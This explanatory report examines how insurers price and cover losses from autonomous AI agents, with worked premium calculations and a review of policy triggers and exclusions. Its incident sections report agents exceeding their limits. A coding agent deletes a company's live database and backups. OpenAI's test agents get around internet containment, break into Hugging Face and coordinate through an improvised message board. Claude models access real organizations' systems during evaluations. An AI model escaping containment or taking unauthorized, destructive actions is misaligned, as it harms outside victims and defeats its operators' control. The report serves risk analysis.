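# Insurance pricing of autonomous AI agent risk and its effect on deployment

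## How insurers set a price, and what cyber insurance covers

An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it and acts through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, place orders and repair networks. An agent can also delete a database, leak customer records or pay the wrong account. Insurers are starting to ask which of these losses they can cover and how much to charge. Self-replicating agents are the hardest case because they can start copies of themselves on other machines without a person's help, so one fault could reach many companies.

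A company that pays more to insure a risky agent has a reason to use it less or choose a safer one. Whether premiums have that effect depends on how insurers calculate them and on who pays. The closest existing product to AI agent insurance is cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks on computer systems and from failures of those systems.

When an agent causes a loss, the developer, the deployer or an outsider may bear it. The developer trains and releases the underlying AI model. The deployer uses an agent in its own business or product. An outsider is anyone else the agent harms, such as a customer, a supplier or a company whose servers the agent breaks into. Suppose an online shop deploys a purchasing agent that runs on a developer's model. If the agent wipes the shop's stock records, the loss falls on the shop. If it exposes customers' card details, the customers harmed may sue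 the shop, the developer or both. Any of these parties could buy insurance. An outsider's policy on its own losses can pay without anyone settling who was at fault, whereas a liability policy covers claims that the policyholder is legally responsible for someone else's loss.

### Pooling and the premium

Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 2% chance a year of losing $500,000. An uninsured company either loses nothing or takes a loss that might ruin it. Its expected loss, the probability of a loss times the size of that loss, is $10,000 a year. An insurer that covers all 1,000 companies can expect about 20 losses a year. If the losses are independent, meaning one company's loss doesn't change another's chance of a loss, the number will be between 12 and 28 in about 19 years out of 20.

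This is pooling, and it greatly reduces how much the average loss varies. For a single company, the standard deviation of the yearly loss, which measures how far losses spread around their average, is $70,000, or seven times the expected loss. Averaged over 1,000 independent companies, it falls to about $2,200 per company, because averaging divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of policies. This reduction depends on the losses being independent. If one cause struck all 1,000 companies together, with the same 2% probability, the expected loss per company would still be $10,000, but the insurer would face no claims in most years and $500 million in claims in about one year out of fifty.

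The premium is the price of a policy for a stated period, usually a year. To calculate it, the insurer first accounts for the deductible, the part of a loss the policyholder pays first, and the limit, the most the insurer will pay. If each company in the example has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $400,000, then on a $500,000 loss the policyholder pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $400,000, and the policyholder pays the last $50,000. The insurer's expected loss is 2% of $400,000, or $8,000. If losses of several sizes are possible, the insurer repeats this calculation for each size and adds the results.

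An insurer that charged only $8,000 would soon fail. It adds a loading for expenses, profit, uncertainty and the cost of capital. Say that commission, staff and claims handling come to $4,500 per policy and the other items to $2,500:

Premium = expected loss ($8,000) + loading ($7,000) = $15,000

The insurer must keep money ready for the year with 28 claims, and the capital item covers the return that investors want for supplying it. The uncertainty item covers the chance that the 2% is wrong. An insurer that thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 4% will charge more than one that has watched thousands of similar companies for a decade.

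Two ratios describe how such a policy performs. The loss ratio is claims divided by premium, here $8,000 over $15,000, or 53%. The combined ratio adds expenses to claims before dividing by premium, which gives 83%. If the combined ratio is above 100%, the insurer pays more in claims and expenses than it collects in premiums.

Insurers also buy insurance against their own losses, called reinsurance. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and the same percentage of the claims. Under an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only the part of a loss above a set amount. *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, an analysis by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings with data to July 2026, describes cyber as one of the most heavily reinsured lines of business, with quota shares still the usual form. Reinsurers pass on little of this risk. They can sell some of it to investors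 through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens, but cyber bonds make up only 1.3% of that market. Reinsurance does not make every risk insurable. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) concludes that some cyber losses are too large or too uncertain for insurers to take on. The report's publisher, the Geneva Association, is made up of the heads of insurance companies and has no obvious reason to understate what insurers can do.

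The calculations so far assume the 2% is fixed for each company, but insurance can change it. A policyholder has less reason to prevent a loss once someone else will pay for it, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Deductibles exist partly to limit this problem, since the company in the example still loses the first $50,000.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to buy insurance priced for the average buyer. Suppose half of the 1,000 companies have a 1% chance of a loss and the other half 3%, and the insurer cannot tell which is which. The average expected loss is still $8,000 per company, but for the safer companies it is only $4,000. If enough of them decline to buy, the insurer is left with mostly 3% companies, each with an expected loss of $12,000, and has to raise its price. Cyber insurers try to sort buyers by asking about their security, and they often require minimum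 standards. According to Pain and Romanosky, most insurers still struggle to judge the risk because they see little of a client's internal systems and the threats keep changing.

Economists also distinguish between how carefully a firm does something (its care level) and how much of it the firm does (its activity level). A company raises its care level if it requires a person to approve every large payment its agent proposes, and lowers its activity level if it cuts the agent's work from 10,000 payments a day to 1,000. An insurer that asks only about safeguards will measure care level but not activity level.

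### What a cyber policy pays for

A typical cyber policy covers non-physical damage from both attacks and accidents, according to *Cyber insurance* (2026), an annual review by the German reinsurer Munich Re. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses. If criminals lock a manufacturer's systems and demand money, it can pay for investigating the attack, restoring data, repairing systems, the profit lost while production is stopped (business interruption) and, in many policies, the ransom. Third-party cover pays legal costs and damages when, for example, customers sue over stolen data. First-party claims make up 62% of the claims that Munich Re actively manages.

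A policy pays for these losses only if a trigger occurs, meaning a kind of event that the policy specifies. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, lists "security failure", "privacy event", "unauthorized access" and "network interruption" among the usual terms, and warns that their definitions vary materially between policies. An exclusion removes a kind of loss that the policy would otherwise cover. Many policies can pay for a loss that no criminal caused. Munich Re counts one non-malicious loss for every three malicious ones, and sees non-malicious losses, which include those from human error and faulty software, becoming more important. This matters for agents because their mistakes can look more like faulty software than like a break-in, although whether the insurer pays depends on the wording of each policy.

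Some policies also cover the policyholder's lost profit when the outage is at a supplier or service provider, and insurers have been extending this cover. A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for more than a month and left many small suppliers unable to sell to it. Dyson (2026) reports for S&P Global that insurers have since designed products for suppliers in that position. The extensions make policies more useful, but they also mean that one outage can cause insured losses for many policyholders at once. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* describes a joint industry model of malicious software and gives the example of a central IT provider whose failure halts many companies that no one has attacked. Cover for such losses differs so much between policies that the total amount insured is hard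 to estimate.

The available evidence suggests that cyber insurance does pay out. Pain and Romanosky cite data from the United States, Canada and Britain showing that insurance covered close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders. Large losses are less well covered because companies tend to buy low limits. Marsh, an insurance broker, told The Business Times that the vast majority of its clients choose limits below their maximum probable loss (*Singapore firms snap up cyber insurance, but coverage gaps persist*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

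Businesses also buy older kinds of insurance alongside a cyber policy. General liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property through its ordinary operations. Product liability insurance pays when a defective product that the business made or sold causes the injury or damage. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for a client's financial loss after negligent advice or service, and technology firms buy a version that covers customers' losses when their software fails. For a maker of internet-connected heating controls, a visitor's fall in the lobby would be a general liability claim, a house fire started by a faulty control would be a product liability claim, and a client's loss from a badly designed heating system would be a professional liability claim. If attackers shut down the maker's own servers, it would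 turn to its cyber policy, because the other three cover harm to others and would not normally replace its own lost profit.

### The cyber market and its price cycle

Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* puts worldwide cyber premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and forecasts around $28 billion by 2030. That would take growth of about 13% a year, although Munich Re also says that growth has slowed over the past three years. Recamara's *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* quotes an earlier, slightly higher Munich Re forecast of more than $30 billion. The research firm GlobalData expects $16.6 billion in 2026 and $18.3 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. The market would have to grow by about 15% a year after 2027 to reach $28 billion by 2030, so the forecast from Munich Re,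 which sells cyber reinsurance, looks optimistic.

Cyber insurers raised prices sharply in 2020 and 2021 after a surge in ransomware claims, and prices have been falling since the third quarter of 2023, according to Dyson. The usual measure is Marsh's quarterly index, which compares rates with those of a year earlier. Global cyber rates fell 7% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Cash.Online's *Prämienrückgang in der Industrieversicherung setzt sich fort*, and 5% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to the Polish report *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku*. They fell 4% in the third quarter, the thirteenth consecutive quarterly decline, while US rates were flat after a run of declines, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. The index leans towards larger accounts (Carrier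 Management, 2026). Rate changes also differ widely between companies. In Britain, rates fell 7% overall in the first quarter of 2026 but 19% for companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion, according to the Marsh broker whom Dyson interviewed. The broker added that prices remained above their pre-2019 levels.

US cyber premiums grew by 3.5% in 2025, to $9.46 billion, while the number of claims that US-based insurers reported rose by 20%. These figures come from the state insurance regulators' annual report, as cited in Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. The loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, the same as in the worked example above. The number of policies grew by 33%, faster than the number of claims, so part of the explanation is that insurers collected less for each policy, and the typical policyholder did not necessarily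 become riskier. AM Best, another rating agency, notes in its *Best's Market Segment Report* that a rising loss ratio led at once to higher prices during the ransomware surge, whereas this time prices kept falling.

S&P Global Ratings thinks the fall in prices may be close to its end, and describes two ways it could end. In the first, insurers raise rates gradually as claims grow more expensive, and keep their combined ratios below 100%. In the second, competition holds prices too low for another year or two, and insurers make underwriting losses, then raise rates sharply and cut back cover, as they did in 2021. S&P considers the gradual path more likely because US price cuts were already slowing. It expects claims to rise because of cheaper and faster attacks with AI, geopolitical tension, and the broader cover insurers have been offering to win customers. Better defences and stricter selection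 of clients have protected profits so far.

Moody's, a third rating agency, has focused more on the threat than on the price. According to Recamara, it warns that AI has cut the time an attack takes from weeks to hours. Recamara adds that falling prices and growing threats have come before market corrections, but the article contains no Moody's forecast that rates will rise.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 give some support to the warnings. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, and a Marsh executive told Reuters that AI could account for a significant number of them. These figures cover only two short periods at one broker, and they measure the number of incidents, not their cost. But Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has also seen a rise, with monthly incidents since September averaging three times the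 January-to-August level, according to The Business Times. If the rise in incidents leads to more claims, the flat US rates of the third quarter may be the low point of the pricing cycle, but it is too early to tell.

The cycle also limits what anyone can infer about risk from a premium, because part of any price reflects how much capital is competing for the business. A 4% cut lowers the premium in the example from $15,000 to $14,400 and raises the loss ratio from 53% to 56%, even though the risk is unchanged.

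The expected loss from autonomous agents is uncertain. Claims data remain scarce, as Morgan Lewis notes, so an insurer has little basis for estimating the figure set at 2% in the example. Agents also change quickly, so one year's losses may be a poor guide to the risks of the systems companies use the next year. Many companies' agents depend on the same models and platforms, so a single fault could lead to claims on many policies at once.

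## How autonomous agents cause losses and which policies pay

Autonomous agents can cause losses in four main ways. A company's own agent can make a mistake while using access the company gave it. A criminal can use an agent to attack a victim. An agent can leave a test environment and break into an outsider's systems without anyone telling it to. An agent can spread by copying itself to other machines. The first three happened in 2026, and enough facts are public to compare them with ordinary policy wordings.

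Most cyber policies are triggered by a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. An agent can cause the same loss without such an event.

### A company's own agent makes a mistake

In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command to Railway, its cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records harm to both PocketOS and its customers. PocketOS eventually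 recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, which also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

If PocketOS had a typical cyber policy, it could claim for the cost of rebuilding its data and for the profit it lost during the 30-hour outage. Business interruption cover usually starts only after a waiting period. If that period were 12 hours and the insurer paid only for the time beyond it, PocketOS could claim lost profit for 18 hours.

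PocketOS would first have to show that a trigger had occurred. "Unauthorized access" fits badly because nobody broke in. The agent used an access token, a digital key, it found in the company's systems. According to The Verge, PocketOS hadn't realized the token allowed this kind of deletion. An insurer could argue that the token was valid, so the access was authorized. PocketOS could reply that it had never given the agent permission to delete live data.

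The reply is somewhat persuasive, because an employee who steals data may also have a valid password, and policies commonly cover that theft. But the employee knows the theft is forbidden, whereas the agent made a mistake during a routine task. A definition that requires a malicious act, or an act by a person, might not cover the agent's mistake.

"System failure" looks like a better trigger, since many cyber policies pay for some losses that no criminal caused. The insurer could still dispute that it applies, because Railway's system carried out the command correctly and coding agents are meant to run commands. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy forms, told Reuters that when an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion article, *When AI Causes the Loss,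 Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, predicts that a policy becomes less likely to pay as a company gives its agents more autonomy, but it cites no decided claims.

The trigger may be easier to meet if an agent exposes data instead of deleting it. In an example from Reuters, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one of them, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive records. A "privacy event" trigger that depends only on the disclosure could apply even though the company let the agent in.

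If a customer such as a car rental business sued PocketOS over lost bookings, the claim would fall under a different policy, PocketOS's professional liability (errors and omissions) cover. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li makes a similar distinction between hypothetical cases. He classes an agent's leak of its login details as a cyber loss, and a binding settlement offer sent to the wrong claimant as an errors and omissions loss.

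PocketOS's founder blamed Railway's design more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and let one command erase both without confirmation. An insurer that paid PocketOS could therefore try to recover the money from Railway (subrogation). Railway's insurer might then bear the final cost, even though it had never assessed PocketOS's agent.

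### A criminal uses an agent

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on an unnamed victim's server, deleted databases and left a ransom demand, according to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026). It never stored the encryption key, so paying the ransom could not have restored the records. The agent's code contained a claim that it had first copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig could not verify this.

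A victim of this kind has the simplest claim of the four. An outsider entered its systems without permission, and typical cyber wordings cover unauthorized access whether the intruder is a person or software, according to the British law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Insurers sometimes pay a ransom because rebuilding would cost more, but they would not have had that choice here, so ransom cover would not help. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* points out that the loss would fall on cover for data restoration and business interruption. It adds that the destruction of data after a break-in can require the victim to notify regulators and can lead to claims from others, even if the attacker stole nothing.

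Artzt and deVadoss also write that no person directed the attack. But Sysdig's own research director said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. For insurance purposes, this makes the attack a crime that a person committed using an AI agent, so even a policy that requires a malicious person could pay.

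### An agent leaves its test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, and the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. No person directed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

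The victim's account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is similar. It reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it published the disclosure. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

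Reuters wrote in August that the laboratories' incidents had caused no reported damage, but they still cost money. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. A cyber policy's incident response cover can pay for such work. The trigger is also easy for Hugging Face to meet because it had never given the agents permission to enter its systems. It doesn't matter that OpenAI hadn't told them to enter.

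OpenAI's position as a policyholder would be much weaker. According to Stewarts, a company's cyber policy does not automatically cover its liability for an attack on someone else. The policy would have to include "system failure", and the facts would have to match the definition, which is difficult when the agent acted outside the company's own systems. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agent did not malfunction, because breaking out was the most efficient way to reach its objective. OpenAI could answer that its containment system failed even if the agent did not. A very large claim could then depend on whether "system" in the policy refers to the agent or to its containment.

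Professional liability insurance has two other problems. It generally requires a wrongful act by the policyholder, meaning something it did or failed to do, as Stewarts notes. It also usually covers services to clients, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's client in this test. The wrongful act might be easier to establish than a client relationship. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert on June 27. Such evidence helps a victim who sues, but it can also hurt a policyholder that renewed its cover after the alert without telling the insurer, because liability policies often exclude problems already known when cover began.

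If nobody ordered an attack, it is unclear who counts as the attacker. Li considers it settled that, for civil liability, agents are tools and the law attributes their actions to their owners. But liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so an insurer could ask whether the agent's apparent intentions should also be attributed to its owner. In the records OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that the access was "arguably unauthorized". If that counted as OpenAI's knowledge, the exclusion might apply.

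The better view seems to be that it does not. Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law should hold people and companies responsible because agents have no intentions of their own. A court that followed this reasoning would look at what OpenAI's staff intended. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Anthropic's incidents raise the same issue. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) says the tests involved an outside evaluation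 company called Irregular. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that each model had been told the exercise was simulated and offline. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments.

The mistaken instructions make intent hard to allege, but the access was still unauthorized because only the three organizations could have permitted it. They could therefore claim on their own cyber policies, although the amounts might be small. If an organization spent $20,000 checking its records and changing passwords, a policy with a $50,000 deductible would pay nothing.

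Timing could also affect which policy pays. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Some policies cover events that the policyholder discovers during the policy period, and others cover events that happen during it. An organization that changed insurers in June might have to determine which insurer's policy applies. If any of the three organizations sued, Anthropic and Irregular could also dispute how to divide the liability, and each would involve its own insurers.

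### An agent copies itself

Researchers have seen agents copy themselves in controlled tests, but the 2026 cases above do not include an insured loss from an agent that spread this way. The closest category in the insurance literature is the "AI worm", one of 55 AI threats that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares with insurance products. The paper treats it largely as a way to spread indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page. Such a worm passes instructions from one existing agent to the next, whereas a self-replicating agent would start new working copies of itself.

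A company that found an uninvited copy on its servers would probably have a claim for unauthorized access. Cyber policies also commonly cover infection with malicious code, but a claim on that basis is less certain because the copy might be the same program that thousands of companies run for legitimate work, with only its behavior being harmful. If the copy arrived through a supplier's agent that already had valid access, the company would face the same argument as PocketOS.

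Outsiders harmed by an agent may find it harder to sue than to claim on their own insurance, because once the agent has copied itself several times, they may be unable to tell who started it. Their own policies would then be their only practical source of payment, which makes the exclusions in those policies more important.

### Silent cover and the exclusions of 2026

Silent cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor prices them. The name comes from cyber insurance. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, insurers found that older policies could cover cyber losses that nobody had considered when writing the policies. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, responded by requiring property policies to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly. Under affirmative cover, the policy names AI losses and the insurer charges for them.

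A policy that doesn't mention AI can help the policyholder. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* observes that many traditional policies promise broad cover and contain no AI exclusion. An AI policy, by contrast, may pay only for what it defines. But until there is a claim, neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be sure whether a policy that doesn't mention AI will pay.

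Leung and colleagues tried to measure how far the market has moved by comparing the 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public documents. Only 461 pairs had any visible position. Of those, 52.7% showed affirmative cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. The figure for affirmative cover is an upper bound, because the coders counted a threat as covered even if a product page merely named it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells liability insurance for AI agents, claimed the widest cover, at 44 of the 55 threats. That count is based on AIUC's public descriptions of its product, and signed policies could be narrower.

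The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of Verisk that drafts standard forms for US insurers. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add three optional clauses on generative AI to general liability cover:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
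- CG 35 08 applies to the separate form for products and completed work.

These clauses matter less for the 2026 incidents than their publicity suggests, because the standard general liability form does not treat electronic data as tangible property and would not normally have paid for PocketOS's database anyway. They matter more for agents that control physical equipment. If an agent adjusts a building's heating controls and causes a fire, a general liability policy that doesn't mention AI might pay for damage to a neighbor's building, but the same policy with CG 40 47 might not.

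It isn't clear how many policies contain the exclusions. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed with regulators for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how often the insurer adds it to policies. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted the ISO wording or something broader, but give no count. Leung and colleagues were more cautious in the spring, and coded the exclusions expected from several of the largest insurers as silent until their wording became public.

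For purely financial losses, exclusions in professional liability policies are more serious. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for several lines, including directors' and officers' liability and errors and omissions. Leung and colleagues coded it as excluding 39 of the 55 threats, compared with three for the ISO clauses. The gap is partly because they read the ISO wording narrowly. A court that read "arising out of" broadly could apply the ISO wording to many more losses.

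Much depends on an exclusion's exact wording. An insurer may be able to apply an exclusion for claims "arising out of" generative AI even when AI was only one step in the chain of events. An exclusion for claims "for" AI errors would probably rule out fewer claims. The definition of AI also matters. One form that Bloomberg Law quotes describes AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives". A policyholder and an insurer could disagree about whether that describes an agent that set its own intermediate goals, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for test answers at Hugging Face.

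Definitions can also narrow affirmative cover. Some AI policies cover a model only if the policyholder has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. A company that moved its agent to a newer model mid-year could lose its cover without noticing. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most agents that run on large language models.

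### How cyber insurers are changing their wordings

Cyber insurers, unlike general liability insurers, have mostly avoided adding AI exclusions. Reuters reported in August 2026 that they were mostly clarifying how existing policy language applies to AI instead. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said that underwriters recognize the importance of continuing to cover AI-related events. QBE said that its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. MSIG's head of cyber for North America expected that insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy language as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own.

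All of these companies sell or arrange cyber insurance, and their statements do not bind them when a customer files a claim. QBE's position is more reassuring for Hugging Face or the victim in the Sysdig case than for PocketOS, which suffered a loss without a conventional cyber incident.

Several insurers have made AI cover explicit by adding endorsements, which are clauses that change a standard policy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these typically confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and that cover for fraudulent transfers includes instructions given through deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio). They leave open whether a mistake by the policyholder's own agent, rather than an attack, counts as a security failure.

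An endorsement may also have a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover but only $500,000 for AI claims. If its agent caused a $2 million loss, the policy would pay at most $500,000. An endorsement that appears to extend the policy could therefore reduce cover if the original wording would have paid the claim in full.

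Limits on standalone AI policies are small for the largest buyers. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the chief executive of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but cannot find it. He has an interest in describing the market as short of supply, but the large gap between the two figures makes his claim plausible.

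Evidence from the last months of 2026 is mixed on whether insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company, DLTASKOP, sells evidence that insurers would use to price AI risks, so she benefits if they see a gap. Her claim may hold for general and management liability, but Stewarts found in December that cyber insurance exclusions were not yet widespread in the form that would have stopped a company in Hugging Face's position from claiming. The firm expects brokers and policyholders to resist such exclusions strongly.

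The cyber insurer Cowbell has announced an AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents, available from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy's trigger is a defined "AI Incident", which can include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or exposing data. It can cover misdirected payments, runaway charges for AI services, and claims for injury or property damage.

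This trigger fits PocketOS much better than unauthorized access does, because the policyholder would not need to find an intruder, but it would still need to show what authority the agent had. A company that gives its agent broad access and no written rules might struggle to show that the agent exceeded its authority.

### When one cause leads to many claims

Even a loss that meets the trigger may go unpaid if many other companies suffer it too. Some insurers exclude events in which a single AI failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These exclusions seem to be uncommon so far. Leung and colleagues described them in the spring as a likely next step, and Reuters found in August that parts of the industry were still discussing them. But insurers have a strong reason to want them. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss,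 but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

The exclusion can look arbitrary to the policyholder. A policy may pay if one company's agent deletes its database, but if a faulty model update makes agents delete databases at 500 companies on the same day, the exclusion could leave all of them without cover, even though each company has the same loss.

Exclusions for state-backed attacks can also affect many companies at once. Cyber insurers now use them widely, following bulletins from Lloyd's in 2022 and 2024, according to Stewarts. They would not have applied to the Sysdig case on the known facts, since researchers found a financial motive and no link to a state. Agents may make it harder to judge who is behind an attack, because insurers and investigators have often treated sophistication as a clue, and a small criminal group can now run an agent that does skilled work. If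 a state released a self-replicating agent against one target, insurers would have to decide whether a copy that reached an unrelated company months later was still part of a state-backed attack.

When no exclusion applies, the payment can still depend heavily on whether the losses count as one event or several. Policies commonly treat losses with the same cause, or from a series of related acts, as a single event with one deductible and one limit.

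Suppose a company's agent breaks into three outsiders' systems, and the company's liability policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $400,000 limit for each event. If the company owes each outsider $300,000, the insurer pays $250,000 on each of three events, or $750,000 in total. If the three intrusions count as one event, the loss is $900,000 and the insurer pays only the $400,000 limit. With small claims, the result is reversed. Three separate claims of $40,000 all fall below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one event, they total $120,000 and the insurer pays $70,000. Many policies also cap the total for the year, and a cap of $400,000 would remove the benefit of counting the large losses as separate events.

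The 2026 incidents show how hard it could be to count events. Anthropic's three incidents spanned six test runs and three models. An insurer could count one event because the cause each time was a misconfigured test environment, three because there were three victims, or six because each run was a separate act. OpenAI's agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios. The agents had shared discoveries through an improvised message board, which is a good argument for treating the intrusions as one related series rather than as a separate event for each agent.

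One incident can also fall under several policies. Leung and colleagues describe a case that could be a cyber event under one policy, an agent failure under a second and an excluded loss under a third. Anti-stacking clauses prevent the policyholder from adding the policies' limits together, and the insurers must settle who pays first.

Insurers face the same problem of counting events when they claim on their own reinsurance. Suppose an insurer has excess-of-loss cover for losses above $10 million from any single event, and a fault in one model leads to 40 claims of $400,000 each, or $16 million in total. The reinsurer pays $6 million if it treats the claims as one event and nothing if it treats them as 40. Reinsurance contracts for storms often group all the losses within a fixed number of hours, but an agent that spreads for three weeks doesn't fit such a window. Leung and colleagues note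 that a failure at a model provider also has no outside trigger or measurable severity like a hurricane's.

### The four routes compared

The table below describes typical policies without special AI clauses, except where it names one. "Operator" means the company running the agent.

| Route to the loss | Cyber policy | Professional liability policy | General liability policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own agent errs with valid access (PocketOS) | Doubtful under "unauthorized access"; more likely under "system failure" or, for exposed data, "privacy event" | Can pay clients' claims over careless work, unless an AI exclusion applies | Does not normally pay for lost data; can pay for injury or physical damage unless CG 40 47 applies |
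| A criminal uses an agent (Sysdig's case) | Usually pays the victim to restore data and replace lost profit, unless the attack was state-backed | Can pay if the victim's clients sue over a failed service | Rarely pays, because there is usually no injury or physical damage |
| An agent leaves a test and enters an outsider's systems (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Usually pays the outsider's response costs; doubtful for the operator's liability | Doubtful for the operator, because it needs a wrongful act and the outsider may not be a client | Rarely pays, because there is usually no injury or physical damage |
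| An agent spreads by copying itself (no insured case yet) | Likely to pay for an uninvited copy, but exclusions for widespread or state-backed events could remove cover | Can pay clients' claims if the operator was careless; other victims may have no claim under it | Can pay if a copy causes injury or physical damage, unless CG 40 47 applies |

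## Pricing one company's use of agents

Insurers have almost no past claims to help them price coverage for an AI agent's mistakes. Two proposals from mid-2026 use other data instead. One calculates a premium for a whole company from test results and usage figures. The other prices each task separately, using the log of what the agent did.

Suppose a software company has an agent that maintains its customers' databases and completes 200,000 tasks a year. In 4 of every 100,000 tasks the agent takes a destructive action, such as deleting live records. Staff usually restore the data in time, but 1 destructive action in 10 leads to an insurance claim, so the company can expect 0.8 claims a year. Each claim costs $150,000. The company pays the first $50,000 under its deductible and the insurer pays the other $100,000. The insurer's expected loss is $80,000 a year, or 40 cents a task.

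### A premium built from six factors

The first proposal comes from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout and three of his co-authors work at the agent insurer AIUC, which has an interest in the view that insurers can price this risk. The other authors come from insurers, brokers, AI developers and universities, and they don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. The formula is:

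Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected loss. Severity is the cost of one incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. For the software company, $100,000 × 4 in a million × 200,000 tasks gives the same $80,000 as before.

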